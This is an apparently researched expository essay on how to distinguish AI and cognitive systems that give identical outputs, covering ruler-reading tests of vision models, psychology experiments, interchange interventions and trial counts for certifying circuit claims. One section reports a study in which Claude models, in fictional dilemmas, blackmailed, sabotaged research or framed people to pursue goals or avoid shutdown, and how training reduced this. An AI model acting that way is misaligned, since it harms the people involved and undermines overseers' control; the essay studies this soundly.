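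Three changes are enough to find the exponents. The experimenters relabelled the ruler, which should change the speed in proportion. They resized the whole picture, ruler included, which should leave the speed unchanged. They also stated a different frame rate in the prompt, which should change the speed in proportion. They tested only Qwen2.5-VL-7B with all three changes, although the abstract suggests that they tested every model this way. The table gives the average factor by which this model's reported speed changed.

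| Change | Correct factor | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler lengths halved | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Ruler lengths doubled | 2 | 0.81 |
| Picture size halved | 1 | 0.91 |
| Picture size doubled | 1 | 0.81 |
| Frame rate halved | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Frame rate doubled | 2 | 4.57 |

The reported speed fell by about a fifth whether the ruler's lengths were half or double the true ones. Halving implies an exponent of +0.33 for the ruler, and doubling implies −0.31. No single exponent fits both, so the model is outside the family that the theorem covers. The experiment still shows that the model did not use the ruler properly, but the theorem cannot be used to infer from these results which inputs it did use.

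The models also had to say how far apart the ruler's marks were, and an answer within 10 per cent counted as correct. The ruler showed either the true spacing, half of it or double it, each equally often. No single answer is within 10 per cent of two of these values, so a model that ignores the ruler can be right at most a third of the time on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-30B each got none of 243 right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got one of 240.

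These scores are low partly by accident, because Gemini and Qwen3-VL almost always answered 1 mm and the marks on the ruler were a sixteenth of an inch apart, or about 1.59 mm. On a millimetre ruler, the same answer would have got them about a third of the points without any measuring. The researchers also took the ruler for a millimetre one at first. They noticed the mistake because the speeds they measured from the videos differed by 40 per cent on average from the speed a droplet should reach after falling 6.6 cm.

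In a further test, Khanbayov and colleagues told each model to ignore the video and give the true spacing every time. All three models followed the instruction and scored exactly a third, more than any of them had scored without it. The researchers conclude that none of the models can be distinguished from a version of itself told to ignore the video. That is too strong for Qwen2.5-VL, because its answers changed with the stated frame rate, and a constant answer would not have. It is safe to conclude, more narrowly, that a flat response to the ruler looks the same whether a model can't read the ruler or is following an instruction to disregard it.

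No model showed the correct pattern even when the researchers gave the spacing as text instead, so difficulty in reading the ruler cannot be the whole explanation. The models may have failed to convert pixels to millimetres, or the unusual prompt may have caused their errors. All the evidence comes from 27 clips recorded in one session.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

New inputs can also distinguish models that were trained differently but score almost the same on a particular test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in experiments on Claude, Anthropic's language model. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could pursue a goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22 per cent of trials on average. The researchers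 then trained versions of it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

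In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave a considered answer. The AI itself faced no temptation, so these examples resembled the test much less than the other examples did. Yet they lowered the rate as much as a set 28 times larger did.

The researchers also ran a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in this audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Production models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in situations very different from the test far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter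 account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the original test. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar dilemmas, so we can't tell from a perfect score which kind of training produced it.

The audit shows that the case-trained and advice-trained models were at best test-equivalent. Whatever made the case-trained model behave well on the dilemmas did not extend to the other situations. Perhaps the model had learned to recognise a type of story. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that irrelevant details mattered. Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

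None of this shows that the advice-trained model behaves well for the reasons it learned to give. Those reasons were explanations written for the user, and producing them may have changed the model's conduct without its coming to act on them. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model can fall back on expectations about AI characters learned from fiction. When they trained models on documents about the company's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. That drop is consistent both with the models learning what sort of character to portray and with their learning why blackmail is wrong.

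The advice examples also differed from the dilemmas in subject and in how carefully the researchers had prepared them. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit the company's principles, the rate was 19 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The drop from 15 to 3 per cent is better evidence that the discussion of values mattered, because the AI declined similar bait in both sets. Some of these comparisons gave similar results when every set contained 8,000 transcripts. But the audit is another behavioural test with a finite list of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out misconduct in others.

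### Scanning a list in memory

Psychologists have been trying to infer hidden processes from behaviour for much longer, and they often measure how long an answer takes. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, describes an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People saw a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, a single digit. They had to say whether the single digit had been on the list.

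If people check a memorised list one digit at a time and stop when they find a match, they should recognise the first digit sooner than the sixth. Sternberg found that response time increased linearly with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position. This suggests that people go through the whole list even after finding the digit. The answers alone could not have suggested this, because people would give the same answers whether they stopped early or went on to the end.

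The increase does not show, as Buller also claims, that people do not check all the digits at once. They might make all the comparisons together but divide a limited capacity among them. With k comparisons still running, each might have a 1/(40k) chance of finishing in the next millisecond. The chance that one of them finishes is then about k × 1/(40k), or 1 in 40, whatever k is. One comparison therefore finishes about every 40 milliseconds on average, and a list of n digits takes about 40n milliseconds. A process that made the comparisons one after another in random order, each with a 1 in 40 chance of finishing in each millisecond, would produce the same times. In the 1970s, the psychologist James Townsend proved general results about how serial and parallel processes can mimic each other in this way.

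New inputs can also help distinguish serial from parallel processing. Suppose a task requires people to compare two visible digits with a target, and each comparison takes 100 milliseconds. Blurring the first digit adds 50 milliseconds to its comparison, and blurring the second adds 30. If people make the comparisons one after the other, blurring both digits raises the total from 200 to 280 milliseconds. If they make them together at full speed and wait for the slower one, the total rises only from 100 to 150, because the second comparison finishes before the first. Townsend and others later developed experiments on this principle. These experiments assume that blurring one digit doesn't affect how quickly people process the other. If it does, a serial process could again produce the same response times as a parallel one.

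### Pictures and descriptions in the mind

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as abstract descriptions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A theory of how people store information predicts behaviour only when combined with a theory of how they use it, and two theories that differ about storage can predict the same behaviour if they also differ about use in a way that compensates.

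In Anderson's framework, a process E encodes a stimulus S, a process T transforms the result, and a process D turns it into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now suppose that a rule f translates each picture into a different description, and that f⁻¹ translates it back. A rival theory can use descriptions throughout by adopting the processes

E\* = f ∘ E, T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ and D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹,

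where the process on the right of each expression comes first. When the rival processes run in order, every f meets an f⁻¹ and cancels, which leaves D(T(E(S))). The rival theory predicts the same response to every stimulus. It also has a matching step for each original step, so it predicts the same response times if the matching steps take equally long.

Anderson's example comes from experiments in which people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. According to the picture theory, they rotate a mental image upright in small steps. According to the rival theory, they store a list of lines and angles and change one number, the letter's orientation, in small steps. If the steps take the same time, both theories predict that people need longer for letters that are further from upright. The second process is also simple, since it need not translate the description into a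 picture, rotate the picture and translate it back.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support these conclusions. One criticism was that Anderson assumed an invertible rule connecting the states of the two theories. This assumption excludes some rival theories. For example, a description that records only that a line is "short" does not distinguish between two short lines of different lengths, but a detailed picture does, so an experiment that requires people to compare the lengths could separate the theories. Anderson's proof covers rivals that preserve all the same distinctions. A psychologist can always construct such a rival, but it need not be a theory anyone has proposed. Hayes-Roth also denied that a theory deserves equal credit merely because someone can adjust it to fit the data.

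Behavioural experiments have sometimes led scientists to the right view of internal mechanisms. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of colour vision. In 1856 James Clerk Maxwell showed that three primary colours are enough to match any colour people perceive. Hermann von Helmholtz explained this by proposing three kinds of nerve fibre with different sensitivities, though he admitted there was no anatomical evidence for them. Biologists later found three kinds of colour receptor in the eye. The colour-matching experiments had indicated how many kinds of receptor to look for, but not what the receptors were made of.

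### Response times and errors as evidence

Zenon Pylyshyn, another participant in the imagery debate, wanted psychology to identify the process behind behaviour. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), he points out that if psychology only had to predict behaviour, much of the work would already be done, since physics predicts how people accelerate when they fall off a building.

Buller explains that two procedures are weakly equivalent if their behaviour is equivalent, and strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also correspond one to one and follow each other in the same order. Ruth's and Ivan's ways of squaring numbers are only weakly equivalent.

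Pylyshyn proposed going beyond weak equivalence by ranking problems by difficulty. A psychologist counts the steps a theory requires for each problem and compares the resulting ranking with people's response times or error rates. Ivan needs 16 additions to square 17 and 19 to square 20, so squaring 20 should take longer. Ruth should find 20 × 20 easier than 17 × 17. If a pupil is consistently quicker at squaring 20, that is evidence against the pupil using Ivan's method, even though both methods give the right answers.

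Errors can be just as informative. If a pupil says that the square of 7 is 38, they most likely added the odd numbers from 1 to 13 and left out 11. A slip to a neighbouring entry in the seven times table would give 42 or 56. An answer of 42 would be ambiguous, because it could also come from leaving 7 out of the sum.

Buller objects that errors can't decide between weakly equivalent theories. A mistaken answer is still an output, so theories that match a person's outputs exactly must predict the same mistakes. The objection is correct, so errors can separate only theories that are not behaviour-equivalent. They are still useful in practice, since theories that predict the same correct answers often predict different mistakes.

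Response times face a different objection. A theory may specify how many steps a problem requires, but the time depends on the physical system that carries them out. If the brain can carry out the same step in different ways, a problem with more steps need not take longer. Buller concludes that response times can support one theory over another only if each kind of mental step corresponds to a particular kind of brain process.

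Anderson's problem would remain even if researchers could establish strong equivalence. The rule f matches each state of the picture theory to a state of the description theory and preserves their order, so the two theories are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition. Response times may show that people adjust a letter's orientation gradually without showing whether they are adjusting a picture or a number.

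### Which signals carry over to AI models

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of comparing AI models with people. Some signals that psychologists use have close counterparts in language models, but most can change while the answers stay the same.

| Evidence about people | Counterpart in a language model | Can it change while the answers stay the same? |
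|---|---|---|
| Errors | Wrong answers | No |
| Response time | Time taken to answer | Yes, through a delay or different hardware |
| Response time | Surprisal | Yes, if the model always gives its most probable answer |
| Thinking aloud, or response time | Written reasoning and its length | Yes, if only the final answer counts |

Errors carry over best from experiments on people to tests of AI systems. Shah and colleagues recommend checking the contrasts an experiment was designed to test, because a model can match people's average accuracy and still fail on those contrasts. A developer can train a model to make misleading mistakes, but only by changing some of its answers.

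Response times are less useful for studying language models than for studying people. A standard language model does about as much computation for an easy token as for a hard one, if the preceding text is equally long. The total time therefore depends mostly on how much the model reads and writes, and on the computers that run it. But Buller's objection is easier to meet for a model than for a brain, because engineers know which operations the hardware performs and can measure how long each one takes.

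Researchers often use surprisal as a substitute for response time. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives it, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. People often read high-surprisal words more slowly, but larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. A developer can also change surprisal without changing the most probable answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, halving their logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities, lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.75 and raises its surprisal from about 0.15 to 0.42 bits.

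The length of a model's written reasoning is another measure, since models may write more when a problem is harder. Shah and colleagues warn that length can also reflect instructions or a habit of style. The written steps also don't always match the ones that caused the answer, and people's accounts of their own thinking have the same weakness. Buller describes experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which participants failed to report things that had influenced their answers. People who had only read about the experiments predicted the explanations that the participants gave. Other psychologists have replied that reports are more reliable when people are consciously working through a problem, and the same may be true of some written reasoning by models. An evaluator who relies on that reasoning as evidence of how a model reached its answer would need to show that the answer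 depends on what the model wrote.

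## Interventions inside a network: how they separate equal outputs and what they cost

An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on something by changing that thing and seeing whether the answer changes. Evaluators can do this with a model's written reasoning, and researchers with access to its internals can do it with its activations. An ordinary input sets all the activations at once, but an experimenter can change a few and leave the rest as they were. This is sometimes enough to distinguish two models that give the same output for every possible input.

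### Swapping activity between two inputs

The best-known experiment of this kind is the interchange intervention, which replaces the activity of chosen parts of a network with the activity those parts have on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y, stores the result somewhere inside, and then adds z.

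Now imagine a second network that stores y + z and then adds x. Call the first network left-first and the second right-first. Both return x + y + z for any three numbers, so they are behaviour-equivalent. An experimenter who has one of them, and knows where it stores its intermediate sum, can find out which it is in four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
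2. Run it on a donor input, such as (4, 5, 7), and save the stored sum.
3. Run the base input again, but put the donor's stored sum in place of the base's before the network finishes.
4. Compare the new output with what each hypothesis predicts.

The left-first network stores 4 + 5 = 9 for the donor, then adds the 3 from the base input and returns 12. The right-first network stores 5 + 7 = 12, adds the 1 from the base input and returns 13.

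The swap distinguishes the two networks only if the donor is well chosen. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with the donor (4, 5, 6), for which both networks would return 12, the left-first network as 9 + 3 and the right-first network as 11 + 1. If the donor is (x′, y′, z′), the left-first network returns x′ + y′ + z and the right-first network returns x + y′ + z′. These are equal whenever x and z change by the same amount, so an experimenter who used only such donors could not tell which network it was.

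Nobody knows in advance where a trained network holds an intermediate result, or whether it has one. Geiger and colleagues therefore write the hypothesis as a small causal model, search the network for places that might hold each of the model's variables, and test each place with swaps. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *PLOT* (2026) defines as the fraction of base and donor pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction.

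Geiger and colleagues tried the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "Every baker eats no bread", for example, contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT, an early language model, got 88 per cent of these problems right. Swaps showed that it partly followed the step-by-step logic that had generated the correct answers. A simpler network got 46 per cent right and showed no sign of that logic. The scores alone separated these two networks, and the swaps added evidence of how the better one worked.

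### Recording and ablation

Besides swapping, an experimenter can study the inside of a network by recording activations without changing them, or by ablating a part, which means switching it off, often by setting its activity to zero. The table shows the result of each method for the two adding networks on the base input (1, 2, 3).

| Method | Left-first | Right-first |
|---|---|---|
| Read the output | 6 | 6 |
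| Record the stored sum | 3 | 5 |
| Set the stored sum to zero and read the output | 3 | 1 |
| Swap in the stored sum from (4, 5, 7) and read the output | 12 | 13 |

All three internal methods separate these networks, but they support different conclusions. A recording shows what a part contains but not whether the network uses it. Suppose the left-first network has a spare unit that holds y + z but affects nothing later. A recording would show both sums, but swapping the spare unit's value would leave the output at 6. Researchers often train a small additional model, called a probe, to read a quantity from the activations. Geiger and colleagues built a simple network in which a probe detects information that the network does not use to produce its output.

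Recordings can also fail because they are incomplete. He and colleagues studied a noisy parity network of five units, only three of which are recorded. The two hidden units might be correct 70 and 90 per cent of the time, or 75 and 82 per cent. If the network starts from a known state, recordings of the other three units have exactly the same probabilities in both cases, however long they run. This is because the hidden units affect the recordings only through the product of their average noise factors, which is 0.32 in both cases (0.40 × 0.80 and 0.50 × 0.64). If the experimenter sets one hidden unit by hand even once, the probabilities differ between the two cases.

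Ablation shows that a network needs a part, but it is weaker evidence of what information the part carries. For example, a network that computes x + y + 5 might store the 5 in a separate unit. Setting that unit to zero would change every output, but swapping in its value from another input would change nothing, because the unit holds 5 on all inputs and so carries no information about any of them.

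Published descriptions do not always make clear which experiment the researchers ran. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but notes that some writers count ablations as patches too.

### Further training

Another option is to train both models a little more on the same examples and then compare their outputs. The training software changes the weights, so the tester doesn't need to see them. A customer who can train a company's model through an online service can therefore run this test without any other internal access. The proof that questions can't separate behaviour-equivalent models doesn't apply to this test, because it assumes that the input-output function stays the same throughout.

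Two networks each multiply their input by a weight a and then by a weight b. The first has a = 1 and b = 1, and the second has a = 2 and b = 0.5, so both return any input unchanged. We train each for one step on an example with input 1 and target output 2. Standard training changes each weight by the error, times the rate at which the output changes with that weight, times a small step size. For the input 1, the output is ab, which changes with a at the rate b and with b at the rate a. The error is 1, and we use a step size of 0.1.

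- In the first network both weights rise to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21.
- In the second, a rises by 0.05 to 2.05 and b rises by 0.2 to 0.7, and the output becomes 1.435.

The same training has had different effects on two networks that compute the same function. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that rescaling can change a network's weights greatly without changing its function. Networks with the same function can also differ greatly in sharpness, which is roughly how fast the errors grow when the weights change.

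In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different internal representations, or different functions with the same representations. But if a network must also keep working when random noise disturbs its weights, far fewer representations will do, and they have to be specific to the task.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares three models with nearly matching outputs. The first lacked an unwanted capability, and the researchers trained the other two to imitate it. One imitator had previously had the capability, while the other started from random weights. The researchers then trained all three for 500 steps on examples of the unwanted material. The imitator that had once had the capability regained it much faster than the other two learned it, in both arithmetic and language.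 The imitation was only approximate, so the models were not strictly behaviour-equivalent, but there was little sign of this difference in their outputs before the extra training.

A difference after training is harder to interpret than a difference after a swap. The two multiplying networks perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in the sizes of their weights. Their different responses to training show that they differ internally, but not that they solve the task in different ways.

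### States that no input produces

The swaps in the adding networks produce states that also occur on ordinary inputs. When the left-first network holds the donor's 9 alongside the base's 3, for example, it is in the same state as on the input (4, 5, 3), so its response shows how it handles ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swaps in trained networks often produce states that ordinary inputs do not.

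Suppose a network has two units, and its natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. If an experimenter combines the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second unit's value from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is √2 from (0, 0) and never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues prove that if the experimenter tries enough swaps of this kind, some will leave the natural range unless that range is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods of intervening on trained networks, and all three produced states that differed measurably from the natural ones.

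Often this does no harm, because the later layers ignore the difference. In other cases the altered state activates a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues give an example with three internal units, in which the network assigns an input to class A if any of the units is active. Natural inputs of class A activate the first unit or the second, and natural inputs of class B activate none. The experimenter takes the average difference between the natural A states and the natural B states and adds it to a B state. The network now outputs A, which seems to confirm that it uses this difference to recognise A. But for one of the two kinds of B input, that output comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. When the researchers moved the altered state to the nearest point between natural A states, the effect disappeared.

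Whether such a result is misleading depends on the claim it is used to support. Placing an open chain of wire in the second stage of Sober's machine shows what the counter would do with it, and this is misleading only if it is reported as something the machine does in ordinary use. An altered state can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, and nobody can test every context.

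Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to the search for which part of the activity to swap. The penalty kept the altered states closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty did this without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that keeping the states closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

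### How many trials a claim needs

Even when every swap is harmless, an experimenter can try only some of the possible inputs and donors. He and colleagues worked out how many trials a claim about a mechanism requires. They consider rules that may stop the experiment after any trial and declare the claim established. They call such a rule a certificate of level α if its probability of declaring a false claim established is at most α, however long the experiment lasts.

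The number of trials depends on how easily the true mechanism could be mistaken for one that makes the claim false. Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that falsifies the claim. Let a be a type of trial, such as swapping a particular component, and let wₐ be the share of trials that the experimenter spends on it. The information distance is

D\*(θ) = max over w of [min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))].

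Pₐ(θ) gives the probability of each result of trial a under mechanism θ. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average increase per trial in the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of θ over θ′ when θ is the true mechanism. The minimum picks out the false mechanism that is hardest to exclude, and the maximum gives the best mix of trials against it. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the false mechanisms may approach a value without reaching it.)

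If D\* is zero, a certificate declares the claim established with a probability of at most α, even when the claim is true and however many trials there are. This is the position of someone who tries to identify the recurrent parity network by reading its output at the one delay where it matches the chain. If D\* is above zero, any certificate that is sure to establish the claim eventually needs at least

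log(1/α) / D\*

trials on average. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.0. If D\* is 0.05, the minimum is 3.0/0.05, or about 60 trials.

A yes-or-no trial shows where such a value might come from. Suppose the claim is that swapping a certain set of components changes the answer as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time, and the true rate is 98 per cent. The nearest false mechanism has a rate of exactly 90 per cent, so

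D\* = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.051,

and the minimum is about 58 trials. If the true rate were 91 per cent, D\* would be about 0.00057 and the minimum about 5,200. For small gaps, halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials.

Real experiments need more than the formula's minimum because the experimenter doesn't know the true mechanism and has to learn which trials are most useful. He and colleagues proved that a rule that learns this during the experiment comes arbitrarily close to the minimum as α shrinks. At ordinary error levels, it may still need considerably more. In one simulation with α at about 0.05, their adaptive rule took 4.65 times the minimum on average.

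### One sufficient set, or none smaller

He and colleagues applied the theory to circuits in language models. The components were attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A typical base prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so the correct next word is "John". The experimenter replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with their outputs on the donor prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary". A set suffices at a threshold of 90 per cent if its swaps succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set that suffices.

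To establish that at most three heads suffice, an experimenter needs only one set of three that works, so the minimum testing required is what the best set alone needs. The experimenter can find the set by any method, including guesswork, as long as only trials run after a set is proposed count as evidence for it.

Showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every smaller set, so the minimum numbers of trials add up. If four candidates have success rates of 75, 60, 40 and 10 per cent, and the claim is that none reaches 90 per cent, ruling them out at α = 0.05 takes at least 32, 10, 4 and 2 trials respectively, or 48 in total. The candidate closest to the threshold requires most of these trials. In a language model, the number of candidates affects the total more than how close any one of them is to the threshold.

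One of the models in the study, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 336 attention heads. For the task of naming a country's capital, it took 100 trials to establish that three heads suffice at the 90 per cent threshold, 800 to rule out every head on its own, and 114,148 to rule out every pair. There are 56,280 pairs, and each needs at least two trials. A pair that fails both can be ruled out, since a pair with a success rate of 90 per cent or more would do that at most 1 per cent of the time. The large number of pairs doesn't make the experimenter more likely to conclude wrongly that no pair suffices, because if some pair does suffice, that mistake can happen only if the test eliminates that particular pair.

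### Why a comfortable margin can mislead

A claim can be true by a wide margin and still be hard to establish if it concerns a quantity that an experimenter calculates by selecting something according to one measure and then reporting another. To calculate integrated information, for example, the experimenter selects the cut that does the least damage per severed connection but reports the total damage from that cut.

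He and colleagues describe a four-unit network in which two cuts destroy almost the same amount of information per connection, about 0.09 bits. One severs three connections and destroys 0.27 bits in total, and the other severs ten and destroys 0.89 bits. A tiny change in one unit's reliability can therefore change which cut is selected and lower the network's integrated information from 0.89 bits to 0.27.

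Suppose the true value is 0.89 bits and the claim is that it exceeds 0.5. The claim is true by a margin of 0.39 bits, but an experimenter still has to exclude a very similar mechanism for which it is false. In simulations, moving the network 64 times closer to the tie reduced the margin only from 0.43 to 0.39 bits, but raised the median number of trials from 24,000 to 176 million. Such cases also make the average number of trials hard to plan for. Among 6,000 randomly chosen mechanisms, every true claim held by a margin of at least 0.13 bits, yet the 99th percentile of the minimum number of trials was 880 times the median.

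Circuit size behaves similarly, because it is the size of the smallest set that passes a threshold. In two small language models of the same design, the circuit size at the 90 per cent threshold was two. The best pair of heads succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time in one model and 90.5 per cent in the other. Establishing that two heads suffice took a median of 391 trials in the first model and 72,728 in the second, a difference that cannot be inferred from circuit size alone.

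### Small batches of prompts

Researchers often run a batch of swaps, calculate the success rate and base their claim on that rate. He and colleagues measured how often this goes wrong in six small language models, using claims that overstated the true success rate by half a percentage point. The usual practice accepted the false claim 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The main cause is sampling error. If the true success rate is 89.5 per cent, the rate in a batch of 100 typically varies by about 3 points, so it will often exceed 90. Their certificates accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

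Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, identifies another problem with single reported scores. Researchers often check results during an experiment and stop when they seem good enough, which ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for. By a standard formula, estimating an average score to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,400 trials, but only if the researcher fixes that number beforehand. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the results.

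A score also has no definite meaning without a description of the swaps behind it. An experimenter might swap each variable of a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5. Swapping at 0.5 disturbs the network much more, and an explanation that does well at 0.1 may do badly at 0.5. Asiaee therefore treats the choice of inputs and swaps as part of the claim.

### Audits of seven language models

He and his colleagues tested whether they could predict the cost of a claim before running the experiment. They audited seven language models trained to follow instructions. The models had between 0.36 and 7.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The tasks were the Mary and John task, naming capitals, and answering simple multiple-choice questions. Not every model did every task, so the audit covered 16 combinations of model and task.

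For each combination, the researchers searched for small sets of heads that seemed to suffice and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before starting the live trials, they wrote down claims of the form "at most k heads suffice" at thresholds from 50 to 98 per cent, and a predicted range for the number of trials. Each live trial used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

They registered 224 claims and audited 223, leaving out one that was predicted to need more trials than their limit allowed. They certified 220, after between 32 and 45,329 trials each. The number of trials fell within the registered range for 196 of the 220, or 89 per cent. The ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of outcomes, so the predictions were slightly cautious. The median number of trials was three times the theoretical minimum. In a separate check on new prompts, every certified set exceeded its threshold.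 The three claims they could not certify all concerned the smallest model at the 98 per cent threshold, where the best sets succeeded between 98.0 and 98.1 per cent of the time and 200,000 trials were not enough.

The researchers registered a claim only if the pilot study had already put a set's success rate above the threshold, so they expected nearly all of the claims to hold. The high proportion of certified claims therefore doesn't show that claims about circuits are usually true. The accuracy of the predicted trial counts is more informative, but those counts exclude the searches and pilot studies. The certificates used about 335,000 live trials in total, while the searches and pilot studies used about 8 million interventions, each of which took less computation than a live trial.

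He and colleagues used the same procedure to certify that, in the five models that refused most harmful requests, refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, meaning one fixed pattern of change across many units.

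## Comparisons of trained networks that give the same answers

Researchers designed most of the matching networks described so far, such as the two adding networks, to give the same outputs. These pairs aren't evidence of how often ordinary training produces networks that match in their outputs but differ in their mechanisms. To find out, researchers can train many networks on the same task and compare the mechanisms of those that give the right answers. The result depends on what counts as a different mechanism and on how closely the outputs agree.

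### Circuits of different sizes

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to keep track of parity. Each network reads six bits one at a time and reports after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 gave the right answers for all 64 possible sequences. The researchers measured circuit size with interchange interventions. After a network had read three bits, they replaced the activity of some of its six hidden units with the activity produced by three other bits, and checked whether the network continued as if it had read those other bits. At the 90 per cent threshold, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Two of the 30 networks picked at random differ in circuit size about half the time.

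The networks give the same most probable answer to every six-bit sequence. Their probabilities may still differ, and so may their answers to longer sequences.

The difference in mechanism may also be small. A network can track parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. All 30 networks might do this and differ only in how many units they use to store the bit.

He and colleagues made a similar comparison of language models on the task about Mary and John. They used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and five models of nearly the same design that a Stanford group had trained from different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The table gives each model's accuracy, the success rates of its best sets of attention heads, and its circuit size at two thresholds.

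| Model | Accuracy | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

Some of the differences in circuit size depend on the threshold. The five seed models all need two heads at 90 per cent, but two of them need three at 95 per cent. The gap between GPT-2 small and the others is larger, because its best pair of heads succeeds less than half the time and theirs succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. This gap may not be due to the random seed, since OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on different text and the five newer models scale their attention scores differently.

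The seed models look rather alike. In each, exactly one pair of heads passes the 90 per cent threshold, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The heads' numbers within their layers differ between models, but that numbering is as arbitrary as the numbering of hidden units.

The evidence that these models agree is weaker than the evidence for the parity networks. Accuracy was measured on 4,096 prompts, and a model counted as correct if it ranked the right name above the other name. The models' accuracies differ, so they are not even test-equivalent, and two models that are each right 99.5 per cent of the time may fail on different prompts.

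Three Qwen2.5 models provide a firmer example. All three named capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy on 2,000 prompts. At the 90 per cent threshold, the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models need exactly three heads, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two. The difference of one head also appears at 50 and 95 per cent, so it does not depend on choosing 90 per cent. But the models differ in size and layout as well as in training, and near-perfect accuracy on one kind of question is much weaker than agreement on every input.

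Circuit size can also change within a single model. During the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps, one of the seed models went from needing two heads at the 95 per cent threshold to needing three, then back to two. Its accuracy stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent over those steps, so an evaluator who tracked only accuracy would have missed both changes.

### The clock and the pizza

Counting attention heads can't establish whether two networks follow different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the best-known claim that ordinary training produces different procedures for the same task. They trained networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

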